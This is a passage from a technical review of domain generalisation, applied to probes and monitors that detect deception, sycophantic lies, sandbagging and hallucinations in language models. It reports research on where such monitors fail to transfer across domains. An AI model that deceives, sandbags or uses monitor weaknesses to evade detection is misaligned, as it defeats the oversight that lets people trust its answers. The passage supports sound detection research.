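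If the dimension is d and the developer has n training domains, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen classifier exceeds the error limit in a share of new domains of at most the order of

(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound without the log² n factor, for a slightly larger family of domains and a slightly stricter limit. The number of domains needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a dimension d of 5 would require about 100 training domains if failure is acceptable in 5% of new domains.

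They show that d, the domain shattering dimension, is at most of the order of the *VC dimension* times log(1/α). The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. The number of domains needed is therefore finite for any set of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, but it could be enormous for a large neural network. It can be much smaller when the domains are similar. For example, d is 1 if all the domains are close under a modified version of the distance that Ben-David and colleagues used.

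This guarantee doesn't come from an invariance penalty. The method keeps a domain-specific signal that worked in every training domain, and rejects it only if it failed badly in at least one. If base rates reverse in one domain in ten, three randomly sampled training domains will include no reversal 73% of the time, and the method then selects the source-based monitor. It takes 29 training domains to bring that chance below 5%. The calculation assumes that the new domain comes from the same population as the training domains, which may not be true of a new kind of prompt.

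### How many samples each domain needs

Dwork and colleagues assume accurate estimates of each classifier's error in each training domain. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, asks how much data this kind of assumption requires, and proposes that the number of samples per domain, N, should satisfy

N ≥ χ/(2ε²E) + κV/(εm)

Here E is the number of training domains, V is the VC dimension and ε is the tolerated excess error. The other quantities depend on the loss, the desired confidence and how clearly the inputs separate the classes. Doubling the number of domains halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the formula implies a minimum number of samples per domain no matter how many domains there are.

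The proof contains a false claim, that one classifier trained on the pooled data fits the domains at least as well, on average, as separate classifiers fitted to each one. The separate classifiers fit at least as well as the pooled one, because each minimises the training loss in its own domain. If an input has one label in half the domains and the other label in the rest, a single classifier can't come close to the best rule in both groups, however much data it is trained on. Where all domains share a rule, pooled training can combine their samples, so the minimum number of samples per domain may not be necessary.

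In *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026), Zheng argues that stronger regularisation, a penalty on complicated classifiers, can compensate for small samples. Both of Zheng's bounds also include the distance between the training domains and the new ones, which more data from the same domains doesn't reduce.

### DomainBed and what followed

For several years, the main experimental argument against invariance methods came from DomainBed, a benchmark for domain generalisation with seven data sets and nine baseline methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Earlier papers had used different data, networks and ways of choosing settings, which made their results hard to compare. Under the same conditions, carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best methods across the data sets.

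Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. One such setting is the strength of an invariance penalty, and a developer without labels from the new domain can't tell which strength works best there. A researcher who tunes the strength on the test domain overstates what the method would achieve in practice.

The DomainBed protocol has its own problems. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task doesn't address the use of pretrained weights. A network pretrained on a large image collection may have seen pictures much like those in the supposedly unseen domain, so its score may partly reflect that exposure.

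More recent results no longer support the broad claim that nothing beats ordinary training. The 2026 mixture of experts described earlier, for example, did better on four image benchmarks. But the older invariance methods still fare poorly. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, report these average accuracies, in per cent, on five DomainBed data sets:

| Training method | Alone | With SWAD |
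|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.3 | 66.9 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.6 | 65.4 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 62.6 | 66.8 |
| Domain-adversarial training within each class | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Subspace alignment | 64.6 | 67.9 |

SWAD averages a network's weights over many points in its training. It improved ordinary training more than any of the invariance methods did, although it doesn't enforce invariance. Adding subspace alignment, which Vuong and colleagues propose, gave a smaller gain both with and without SWAD.

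### An explanation from necessity and sufficiency

Vuong and colleagues explain these results by separating the conditions necessary for a classifier to be optimal in every domain from those that are sufficient. They assume that some causal features determine the class probabilities in the same way in every domain, and that the training domains together contain every value of those features.

The classifier must be the best possible in every training domain, and its representation must retain all the information that the input contains about the causal features. The representation may also contain other information. Vuong and colleagues prove that a representation allows a final classifier that is best in every domain if and only if it retains all the input's information about the causal features.

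To guarantee success, the classifier must be the best possible in every training domain and also satisfy one of three further conditions:

- its representation depends only on the causal features
- the training domains contain every combination of causal and nuisance features
- the classifier remains the best possible under every change to the input that preserves the causal features

Alignment aims at the first of these, the theory of invariant risk minimisation relies on the second, and augmentation aims at the third. With only a few training domains, a developer can't verify any of them. In practice, each method only narrows the set of classifiers that fit the training data. That raises the chance of choosing a good one if the good ones remain, but the method fails if it excludes them all.

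When base rates differ across domains, strong alignment forces errors in the training domains, which violates the first necessary condition. Augmentation can violate the second if it changes a causal feature, such as the color of a traffic light. Penalties that compress the representation can discard causal features in favor of simpler ones, such as texture. On PACS, raising the strength of such a penalty from 1 to 100 reduced average accuracy from 88.1% to 75.8%. Accuracy barely changed on photographs but fell from 82.6% to 44.1% on sketches.

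Subspace alignment tries to avoid the conflict over base rates by aligning only inputs to which the classifier gives the same class probabilities. If those probabilities are correct in every training domain, each such group has the same base rates across domains. In Vuong and colleagues' table, the method scored 76.4% on VLCS, a set of photographs from four sources, below 78.6% for domain-adversarial training, although they say it beats all the baselines on every data set. They attribute SWAD's success to richer representations that are more likely to retain the causal features, but the accuracy figures don't test this directly.

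The argument is a good reason not to delete anything that might be causal. It is less helpful for a signal whose meaning changes between domains, because it defines success as being the best possible in every domain at once. No monitor can meet that definition with the 75% content signal as its only input, because the best verdict is always "deceptive" in role-play and always "honest" in factual answers.

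### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shift

A different explanation is that relying on a nuisance feature seldom lowers a classifier's score on the benchmarks. When researchers plot many classifiers' accuracy on the training distribution against their accuracy on a new one, the points often lie near a rising line, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. If relying on nuisance features did serious harm, some of the classifiers that did best on the training distribution should do worse in the new domain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern is an artifact of data sets that are used to test robustness to shifts in spurious correlations but lack harmful shifts of that kind.

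The monitor example shows how this can happen. Suppose different monitors follow the source on a random share q of answers and the 75% content signal on the rest. Their accuracy in training is 75 + 5q, in per cent. If role-play answers in the new domain are deceptive 78% of the time and factual ones 22%, their accuracy there is 75 + 3q. Monitors that rely more on the source are then more accurate in both domains, so plotting new-domain accuracy against training accuracy gives a rising line. If the training base rates reverse in the new domain, accuracy there is 75 − 55q and the line falls. The line rises whenever the source-based rule is more accurate than the content signal in the new domain, so ignoring the source can't improve a monitor's score on a benchmark where the line rises.

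Salaudeen derives a similar condition for a useful test in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. The non-causal correlations must reverse in the new domain or become weak enough relative to the noise. Benchmarks with such a reversal don't show a strong positive correlation between accuracy in the training domain and in the new one.

Average accuracy may hide harmful shifts in some benchmarks. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, which searches a test set for coherent subsets where accuracy on the line breaks down. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks. For example, suppose the source-based monitor is right on 95% of answers in four fifths of a test set and on 20% in the remaining fifth. Its overall accuracy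 is 80%, so it would rank above the content signal, which scores 75%. Because OODSelect looks for subsets where the pattern fails, its results show that such failures exist but not how often a new deployment would consist mainly of such cases.

### Causal features in real tables

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the causal view more directly, without relying on a training method to find the stable features. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, whose inputs were tables of named variables. They sorted the variables by their relation to the outcome, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner.

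In one task, the classifier predicts whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. Of the 25 variables, Nastl and Hardt classed four as causal, including education and former smoking. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" variables also included those that might be both causes and effects, such as diet and exercise, which people often change after a diagnosis. Another six variables, such as high blood pressure, were anti-causal (effects of diabetes).

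In all 16 tasks, classifiers that used every variable were the most accurate in both the training and the new domains, up to the margin of error. Classifiers that used the wider causal set did better than those that used the narrow one. Using every variable also led to no larger a drop in accuracy in new domains than using only causal variables. The drop was significantly smaller than with the narrow causal set in seven tasks, and about the same as with the wider set in 15.

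The comparison with the narrow set is less informative. In two hospital tasks, the narrow set contained only five of 7,491 variables, and in seven of the 16 tasks, classifiers limited to it often did little more than predict the most common class. The wider set still contained 1,445 variables in those hospital tasks, so its failure to do better is more informative.

Five tasks had anti-causal variables. On their own, these variables predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal variables improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. The synthetic task of Joshi and colleagues also had features that were useless alone but helped in combination with others.

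Nastl and Hardt also trained classifiers with invariant risk minimisation and four other causal methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None of these methods improved on ordinary methods that used the wider causal set. The one clear exception to the benefit of using every variable was in predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Removing the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in the new domain. This result also went against the causal view, because that skill is almost certainly a cause of whether the student answers correctly.

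As a possible explanation, Nastl and Hardt observe that if all domains are positive reweightings of one another, the classifier with the lowest error in one domain has the lowest error in all of them. This is true if the domains differ only in how common each input is, but it can be false if the weights also depend on the class. For example, reversing the monitor's base rates reweights the combinations of source and class, which changes the best verdict for each source.

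### What each side concludes

Nastl and Hardt say their findings are consistent with the causal theory but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in data like these. They put the burden of proof on advocates of causal methods to provide real benchmarks where those methods succeed. In their simulations, as in earlier work, causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only when the shift was strong. They say such shifts may occur when predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, or when predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

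*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) accepts the experimental results but argues that they show the theory's assumptions failing, and do not test whether causal predictors generalise better when those assumptions hold. Many of the non-causal features kept a stable relation to the outcome across domains, while several of the causal ones did not. A classifier with access to a larger number of stable features should do better, so the paper finds the result unsurprising. This argument defends the theory, but it also means that a developer can't assume a feature is stable just because it is causal.

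Those who favor removing domain-specific signal can argue that benchmarks without harmful shifts are not evidence against removing it. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises a tendency to assume that ordinary training on very large data sets guarantees accuracy in deployment, and says that some critical situations need more robust models. Those who favor keeping the signal can reply that many of these benchmarks contain real differences between hospitals, years or groups of people, so if harmful reversals are rare in them, they may be rare in deployment too.

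That reply supports keeping the signal for ordinary shifts, but the sample is too small to rule out occasional reversals. If the signal reversed in one new domain in twelve, the monitor's break-even rate, sixteen independently chosen tasks would still include no reversals about a quarter of the time. The tasks also weren't a random sample of possible deployments, and a domain where someone is trying to mislead the classifier would probably differ from all of them.

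### When the developer has a few labels

A small number of labelled examples from the new domain can settle some of these questions. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who has plenty of source data, a few labelled target examples, and partial knowledge of the causes. In its example, a model predicts skin cancer from its causes and symptoms, but the developer doesn't know whether one symptom has the same relation to the disease in the new population. The developer can choose a predictor that uses only the causes or one that also uses the symptom. If the symptom's relation to the disease hasn't changed, both predictors are invariant, and the one that uses the symptom may be more accurate.

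Kostin and colleagues analyse linear predictors of a number, judged by squared error. Let Δ be the gap in target error between the best candidate and the others, k the number of candidates and n the number of labelled target examples. The developer can reliably benefit from the candidates if Δ is at least of the order of

log(k) / n

provided there is enough source data and the distribution of the inputs doesn't change too much. They also prove that below this level no method can reliably match the better of two candidates to within less than the order of Δ, even with unlimited source data. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled examples may require a gap of the order of 1/√n. For a gap of 0.01, and ignoring constants, their procedure needs about 100 labelled examples, while the simple one may need about 10,000.

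In Kostin and colleagues' linear model, causal knowledge helps most when the causal shifts between domains are large. They give two reasons why invariant methods so often lose to ordinary training on realistic benchmarks. The training domains usually don't provide enough information to identify the invariant features, and even when they do, those features may predict the outcome only weakly in the target domain. Protecting against every possible shift is therefore a poor goal for a developer who faces one known domain.

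The monitor is a classifier, so their theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but the same trade-off appears. On 20 labelled answers from the new deployment, the source-based rule would be right about 16 times if the base rates had held and about 4 times if they had reversed. Telling a rule with 80% accuracy from one with 75% would take about 250 labelled answers for a gap of two standard errors, but choosing the wrong one would lower accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

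## What classifiers of language-model behaviour and text show

The monitor for deceptive answers has so far been hypothetical. Researchers have built real ones, mostly as linear probes on a language model's activations, and tested them on prompts and topics that were not in the training data. Their results give evidence about whether any signal indicates deception or error in every domain, and whether a developer can find it using only the training domains.

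### Truth probes that transfer and truth probes that fail

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (such as facts about characters in a novel) and ethical. They presented each statement to Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, as if it were the model's own answer, and averaged the activations over that answer. For each kind, they trained a linear probe on these averages to tell true statements from false. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four.

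Two more data sets tested lying. To collect *sycophantic* lies, Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to science questions, then asked again after an invented expert had stated a preferred answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. In the honest comparison cases, the expert preferred the answer the model had already given. In the *expectation-inverted* data, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so a true one counted as a lie.

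Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these two data sets. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A score this far below 0.5 means the ranking is mostly backwards, and reversing it would give 0.72. The probe had therefore learned something related to truth, but its correlation with the labels was reversed in the training data, much as the correlation between color and label reverses in Colored MNIST.

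A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each as the best single-domain probe. This shows that, besides the truth of the statement and the type of prompt, the activations contain some combination of the two, such as whether the statement does what the prompt asked for. AUROC compares answers within one data set, and every expectation-inverted answer follows the same instruction to be dishonest, so a linear probe with only truth and prompt type as features would rank the answers in each data set by truth alone. It could not rank true statements as honest in one data set and as lies in another.

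But training on all domains does not test domain generalisation, because the probe had labelled examples from every domain. The result shows that a shared direction exists, but not that a developer who hadn't thought of sycophancy would find it. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data available, and warn that the probe may still miss new types of deception.

How well a truth probe transfers also depends on how the language model was trained. In base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the corresponding chat models, they scored 0.62 at 70 billion parameters and 0.59 at 8 billion. The probes' alignment changed in a similar way in two pairs of Qwen models, but only with stronger regularisation. A developer who retrains the language model may therefore need to retest how well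 the probe generalises.

### Do different domains have different directions?

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that probes for *hallucinations*, answers that are false or unsupported, don't point roughly the same way when trained on different data sets, as they should if a single direction marked false answers in every domain. They used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three data sets that pair factual answers with hallucinated ones. For each data set, they took the difference between the average representations of factual and hallucinated answers.

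The cosine similarity between these directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged about 0.12 in absolute value between directions from different data sets, and 0.85 between directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. Random directions in a space of this size would average 0.013, so the directions from different data sets are nearly at right angles but not completely unrelated.

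Lee and colleagues suggest that the data sets contain different types of hallucination, each with its own direction. The directions could instead reflect how people constructed each data set. Lee and colleagues argue that the agreement between the directions from the two halves of TruthfulQA counts against this explanation. But the halves share a format and a method of construction, so an artifact of the data set would also make their directions agree.

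Ordinary cosine similarity can also make two probes look more different than they are. A language model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, but cosine similarity gives every direction equal weight. Ying and colleagues instead compare two probes with weight vectors w_A and w_B by their *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

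Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose the data have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and the two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −24/26, or −0.92, which suggests they are nearly opposites. Their Mahalanobis similarity is (100 − 25)/(100 + 25), or 0.60, because they agree along the direction where the data vary most.

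Across pairs of data sets, the Mahalanobis measure explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This close fit is partly expected, because the measure equals the correlation, on the test data, between the transferred probe's scores and those of a probe trained on the target data. A transferred probe whose scores closely match the target probe's should perform well on that data. Calculating the measure requires a probe trained on target labels, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

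Probes still transfer poorly between data sets. Lee and colleagues adapted probes on Mistral-7B from one data set to another with 500 labelled target examples. The adapted probes averaged an AUROC of 0.703, against 0.931 for probes trained fully on the target. In a small pilot with another model, the direction from paired examples in TruthfulQA scored 0.477, about chance, on the model's own answers. The questions were the same, so changing who wrote the answers was enough to make the direction useless.

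Lee and colleagues also found that deleting the direction of the difference between the class averages reduced detection within a data set to chance. The deletion makes the averages equal, and Belrose and colleagues' theorem implies that no linear classifier can then beat a constant guess, so the result doesn't show that this one direction carries the whole signal. Using only that direction gave an AUROC of 0.834, while a regularised linear probe on the full representation reached 0.952.

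### General and specific directions in the same model

Ying and colleagues conclude that directions of different generality coexist. To separate them, they used a two-stage version of null-space projection:

1. Apply null-space projection with probes trained on all domains together, and record the deleted directions as the general ones. Then do the same for groups of domains that still share a signal.
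2. Train probes on each domain separately, using what remains. These give the domain-specific directions.

The first five directions from the first stage were all accurate across every domain. The very first ranged from 85% accuracy on logical claims to 100% on insider trading, a test in which a model acting as a trader may lie about its use of inside information. Each direction is at right angles to the others, so deleting one general direction does not remove the shared signal. The directions from the second stage were accurate in their own domain and mostly near chance elsewhere. (The paper's text and appendix give different numbers of directions for the intermediate groups, so it isn't clear how many directions each group shares.)

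A direction that works in one domain may represent a kind of truth particular to that domain or some accident of the data set. Null-space projection cannot distinguish the two, since it finds any direction that predicts the labels. Another language model wrote most of the statements and their false versions, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious features.

Ying and colleagues also used LEACE to erase the signal for one kind of truth, then retrained the probes. A probe trained on another kind still worked perfectly on its own domain but fell to chance on the erased one. It transferred well to some of the remaining domains and failed on others. In a simple model that Ying and colleagues fitted to these results, most of the signal came from directions shared by three to six domains. The mixture of experts described earlier is designed to keep features like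 these, which are reliable in some domains but not all.

A direction that predicts truth need not affect the model's output. Ying and colleagues tested this by adding directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it answered 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction reduced the difference by 0.07.

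Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe may build a general direction by summing specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model's answers. They note that the test favored directions learned from facts, because the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The sycophancy direction on its own did even more harm than the general one. The general direction can still help a monitor, which has to detect falsehoods but not prevent them.

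### Finding the shared signal without target labels

A developer with data from only one source has to find the part of the signal that will transfer to other data. Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied this problem in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They used probes trained only on role-play prompts, some of which gave a language model a reason to lie. They tested the probes on insider trading reports and on *sandbagging*, where the model deliberately does badly at a task.

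Yoo and Skapars first expressed the role-play activations as *principal components*, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the data vary along them, and kept the first 100. They then searched for a useful subset of these components. At each step, they trained a probe on role-play data for each candidate subset, measured its AUROC on labelled target data and added the component that raised AUROC most. They stopped when no component improved AUROC by more than 0.001. The search selected about 15 components on average, and they tested the resulting probe on target examples that the search had not used.

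This search needs target labels, so it shows what is possible rather than what a developer could do in a new domain. To choose components without target labels, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the eight role-play examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated how likely that difference was to help detect deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars told it to give low ratings to surface features such as wording. They kept the 19 components that received the highest observed rating in two separate runs.

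| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, full representation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play data, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target data, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The probe trained on role-play data came close to the one trained on target data once it used the right components. Most of the loss in transfer therefore came from features of role-play that the full probe had learned to rely on. Choosing components by description achieved 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. On a third target, the full probe already scored 0.874, which left little room to compare methods.

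Simpler rules did not find the transferable components. Keeping the components that the role-play probe weighted most was no better than using the full representation. Keeping those weighted most by a probe trained on the target domain worked well on insider trading but was worse than chance on sandbagging. This may be because a component can separate honest from deceptive answers in both domains but in opposite directions. A probe trained on role-play would then give that component a weight with the wrong sign for the target domain.

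The descriptions help explain the partial success. One highly rated component contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, which could plausibly mark deception in many settings. The language model gave a low rating to another, which contrasted medical or leave-related language with project updates. But the search with target labels had chosen that component for both harder targets, so a feature that sounds irrelevant can still help.

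This is evidence that deleting source-specific features can improve transfer, but that data from one source aren't enough to identify which features to delete. Here that information came from what the language model had learned about deception in general, much as it comes from a developer's knowledge of the causes in the causal view. The 19 components also did much better on the two harder targets than the 19 with the largest variance, so the gain didn't come only from using fewer dimensions. A comparison with random sets of 19 would have tested this more thoroughly. The role-play data contained only 59 honest answers, and all the tests used one model.

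### Removing the question from the answer

Domain information in an answer's representation often comes from the question. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray From Questions*, use this fact to detect hallucinations with *question-answer orthogonal decomposition* (QAOD). It works as follows:

1. At each layer of the language model, take the representation of the question's last token, h_Q, and of the answer's last token, h_A.
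2. Remove from h_A its component in the direction of h_Q:

v = h_A − (h_A·h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q

3. Score each layer by how far apart the average v is for correct and hallucinated answers, relative to the variation within each class. Choose 15 layers with high scores, reducing a layer's score if it resembles one already chosen.
4. Within each chosen layer, score individual coordinates in the same way and keep the best ones until they account for 90% of the total score.
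5. Train a small neural network on the remaining values, either from v alone or from v and h_Q together.

For example, if h_Q is (3, 4) and h_A is (5, 10), their dot product is 55 and the squared length of h_Q is 25. QAOD subtracts 2.2 × (3, 4), or (6.6, 8.8), from h_A, which leaves v = (−1.6, 1.2). Null-space projection deletes the same directions from every input, but QAOD deletes a different direction for each question, so it doesn't guarantee that a probe can't identify the domain.

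Yao and colleagues tested both versions on four language models and four sets of questions. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the others cover general knowledge and reading comprehension. They compared QAOD with SAPLMA, an earlier probe that uses only the answer's representation. When training and test questions came from the same data set, the AUROCs averaged over the four models were:

| Input to the detector | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | BioASQ |
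|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer (SAPLMA) | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.775 | 0.799 |
| Answer without the question's direction | 0.858 | 0.811 | 0.781 | 0.776 |
| The same, plus the question | 0.906 | 0.839 | 0.812 | 0.841 |

The version that kept the question had the highest score for every combination of model and data set. The ranking changed when Yao and colleagues trained the detectors on the three general data sets and tested them on BioASQ:

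| Language model | Answer (SAPLMA) | Answer without the question's direction | The same, plus the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.592 | 0.722 | 0.710 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.568 | 0.756 | 0.653 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.553 | 0.767 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.743 |

Removing the question's direction gave the best transfer for all four models. On average, the detector with this direction removed scored only 0.02 lower on BioASQ than the same detector trained on BioASQ. Adding the question back improved in-domain detection but made transfer worse.

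Advocates of removal would expect this trade-off, but the question also carries some signal that transfers. In a separate test on Qwen3-14B, a detector that used only the question scored 0.711 on BioASQ, while one that used only the answer scored 0.661. The model's representation of a question may reflect how hard that question is for it.

The size of QAOD's advantage varies. The results in the table come from a single training run for each detector. Over five runs on Qwen3-30B, SAPLMA averaged 0.724 and QAOD 0.768, a much smaller gap than in the table. On Qwen3-14B, SAPLMA averaged 0.514 and QAOD 0.777. Using the question and answer together without removing anything scored 0.761 on Qwen3-30B, only slightly below QAOD's 0.775 in the same comparison, but on Qwen3-14B it scored 0.699, compared with QAOD's 0.767. Removing a random direction did worse than QAOD on both models.

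Yao and colleagues also measured how closely each part of the answer's representation aligned with the hallucination labels and with the domain. On their scale, known as linear CKA, 0 means no linear relationship. These are the values after they selected layers and coordinates:

| Model and part of the representation | Alignment with hallucination | Alignment with domain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
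| Qwen3-14B, whole answer | 0.069 | 0.202 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-14B, along the question | 0.065 | 0.151 | 0.434 |
| Qwen3-14B, without the question's direction | 0.072 | 0.109 | 0.663 |
| Qwen3-30B, whole answer | 0.056 | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3-30B, along the question | 0.044 | 0.184 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3-30B, without the question's direction | 0.077 | 0.136 | 0.564 |

Removing the question's direction nearly halved the alignment with the domain without reducing the alignment with hallucination. Before layers and coordinates were selected, however, it reduced the alignment with hallucination on Qwen3-14B from 0.099 to 0.068, so it also removed some class signal. QAOD removes only part of the domain signal, and a detector could still learn a good deal about the domain from v. The transfer result doesn't support marginal invariance as a goal, and it rests on a single new domain.

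Lee and colleagues trained a network with a domain-adversarial term to detect hallucinations from features that hide the data set. It had an average in-domain AUROC of 0.795, while an ordinary network and a regularised linear probe both reached 0.952. Hiding the domain seems to have removed signal that helps detect hallucinations, although poor tuning could also explain the lower score. The comparison doesn't include how well the adversarial features transferred to other data sets, so it can show only a drawback of invariance and not a benefit.

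### One probe or several

If a shared signal is hard to find, a developer could train a separate probe for each kind of deception, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements after an honest or a dishonest system prompt, then trained a probe to tell which prompt the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement was true. They used different pairs of prompts to train probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and white lies.

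A probe trained with a standard pair of prompts had a mean AUROC of 0.689 on ten test data sets. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the specialised probes for each data set gave 0.797. The largest gain was on a test in which models face pressure to contradict facts they know, where a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 and the standard probe 0.374.

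Natarajan and colleagues chose the specialised probes after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit on what choosing among them could achieve. Chance alone would produce some of the gain. If all 16 probes were equally good and their measured AUROCs varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would appear about 0.035 better than the average. To check for this, they chose a probe on half of each data set and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real.

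A developer would have to choose the probe in advance, based on the kind of deception they expect. Natarajan and colleagues tested this approach on artificial data for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for only 8 kinds, although it beat the standard probe for 12. Several kinds were easy for many probes to detect, and the scores of six probes had correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. Natarajan and colleagues accept that their probes may partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

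The standard probe fails on an example in which the model is prompted to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, but gives a truthful, damaging answer. The standard probe labels the answer deceptive, while the probe for overt lies labels it honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the expectation-inverted data, where the label also depends on whether honesty means telling the truth or following the prompt. A developer has to choose a definition of honesty before looking for a signal that every domain shares.

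Probes trained on labelled examples from each test data set had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten data sets. Gemma's activations therefore contained enough information to detect nearly every kind of deception tested, but neither a shared probe nor a specialised one, both trained on other data, came close to using all of it.

### How diverse the training data should be

In these studies, more varied training data helped, but only some kinds of variety mattered. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the facts only 2.5%. Repeating the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B gave 71.0% and 4.5%. Adding facts about more subjects would therefore have improved performance little. Ying and colleagues, however, solved the problem of sycophantic lies by adding such lies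 to the training data.

The structure of the probe can replace some of this variety. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect harmful requests about cybersecurity. The domains differ in length, because the training prompts are short but a harmful request in deployment may appear beside hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code.

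A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores, so a short harmful request barely changes the result for a long prompt. Suppose a request of 50 tokens scores 10 per token, and 99,950 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each. The average is about −0.99, so the probe labels the prompt harmless. Kramár and colleagues instead divided the prompt into overlapping windows of ten tokens and used the highest window score. In this example that score is 10, no matter how much code surrounds the request.

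| Probe | Long prompts in training | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | No | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weights for tokens) | No | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest window score | No | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention | Yes | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Changing either the probe's structure or its training data fixed most of the problem with length. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its misses from 87.9% to 1.3%, but cost about 22 times as much as training on short ones. The window method did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts, because surrounding text can't dilute the score. Here the developer uses knowledge of the nuisance to build in a form of invariance, without having to remove information about prompt length from the representation.

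Using a maximum can produce many false alarms. If each of 1,000 independent windows had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, at least one would raise an alarm in 63% of harmless prompts. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes, which used the highest score from individual tokens, missed no harmful long prompts but flagged 82% of ordinary ones. The classifier's structure therefore has to limit false alarms as well as misses.

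Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable structure and diverse training data to generalise broadly. They found no probe that was best under every change of domain. Attention probes worked well on public data sets where the training and test data came from the same distribution, so a developer who compared structures only on such data could choose one that fails on long prompts. A new structure also can't help with every kind of change. The window method works because the meaning of a harmful request doesn't depend on the code around it, but whether an answer is sycophantic can depend on what the user said earlier.

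### Machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text can likewise use signals shared across domains or signals specific to one domain. Zhou and colleagues' detector, described earlier, is designed to use features that remain useful when the topic or generator changes. DoGEN instead combines several detectors, each specialised in one domain. A domain classifier estimates which domains a text resembles and weights each detector's output accordingly.

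Suppose the domain classifier gives a text a 70% probability of being news and a 30% probability of being fiction. If the news expert's estimate of the probability of machine authorship is 0.9 and the fiction expert's is 0.2, the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Reversing the weights would give 0.41.

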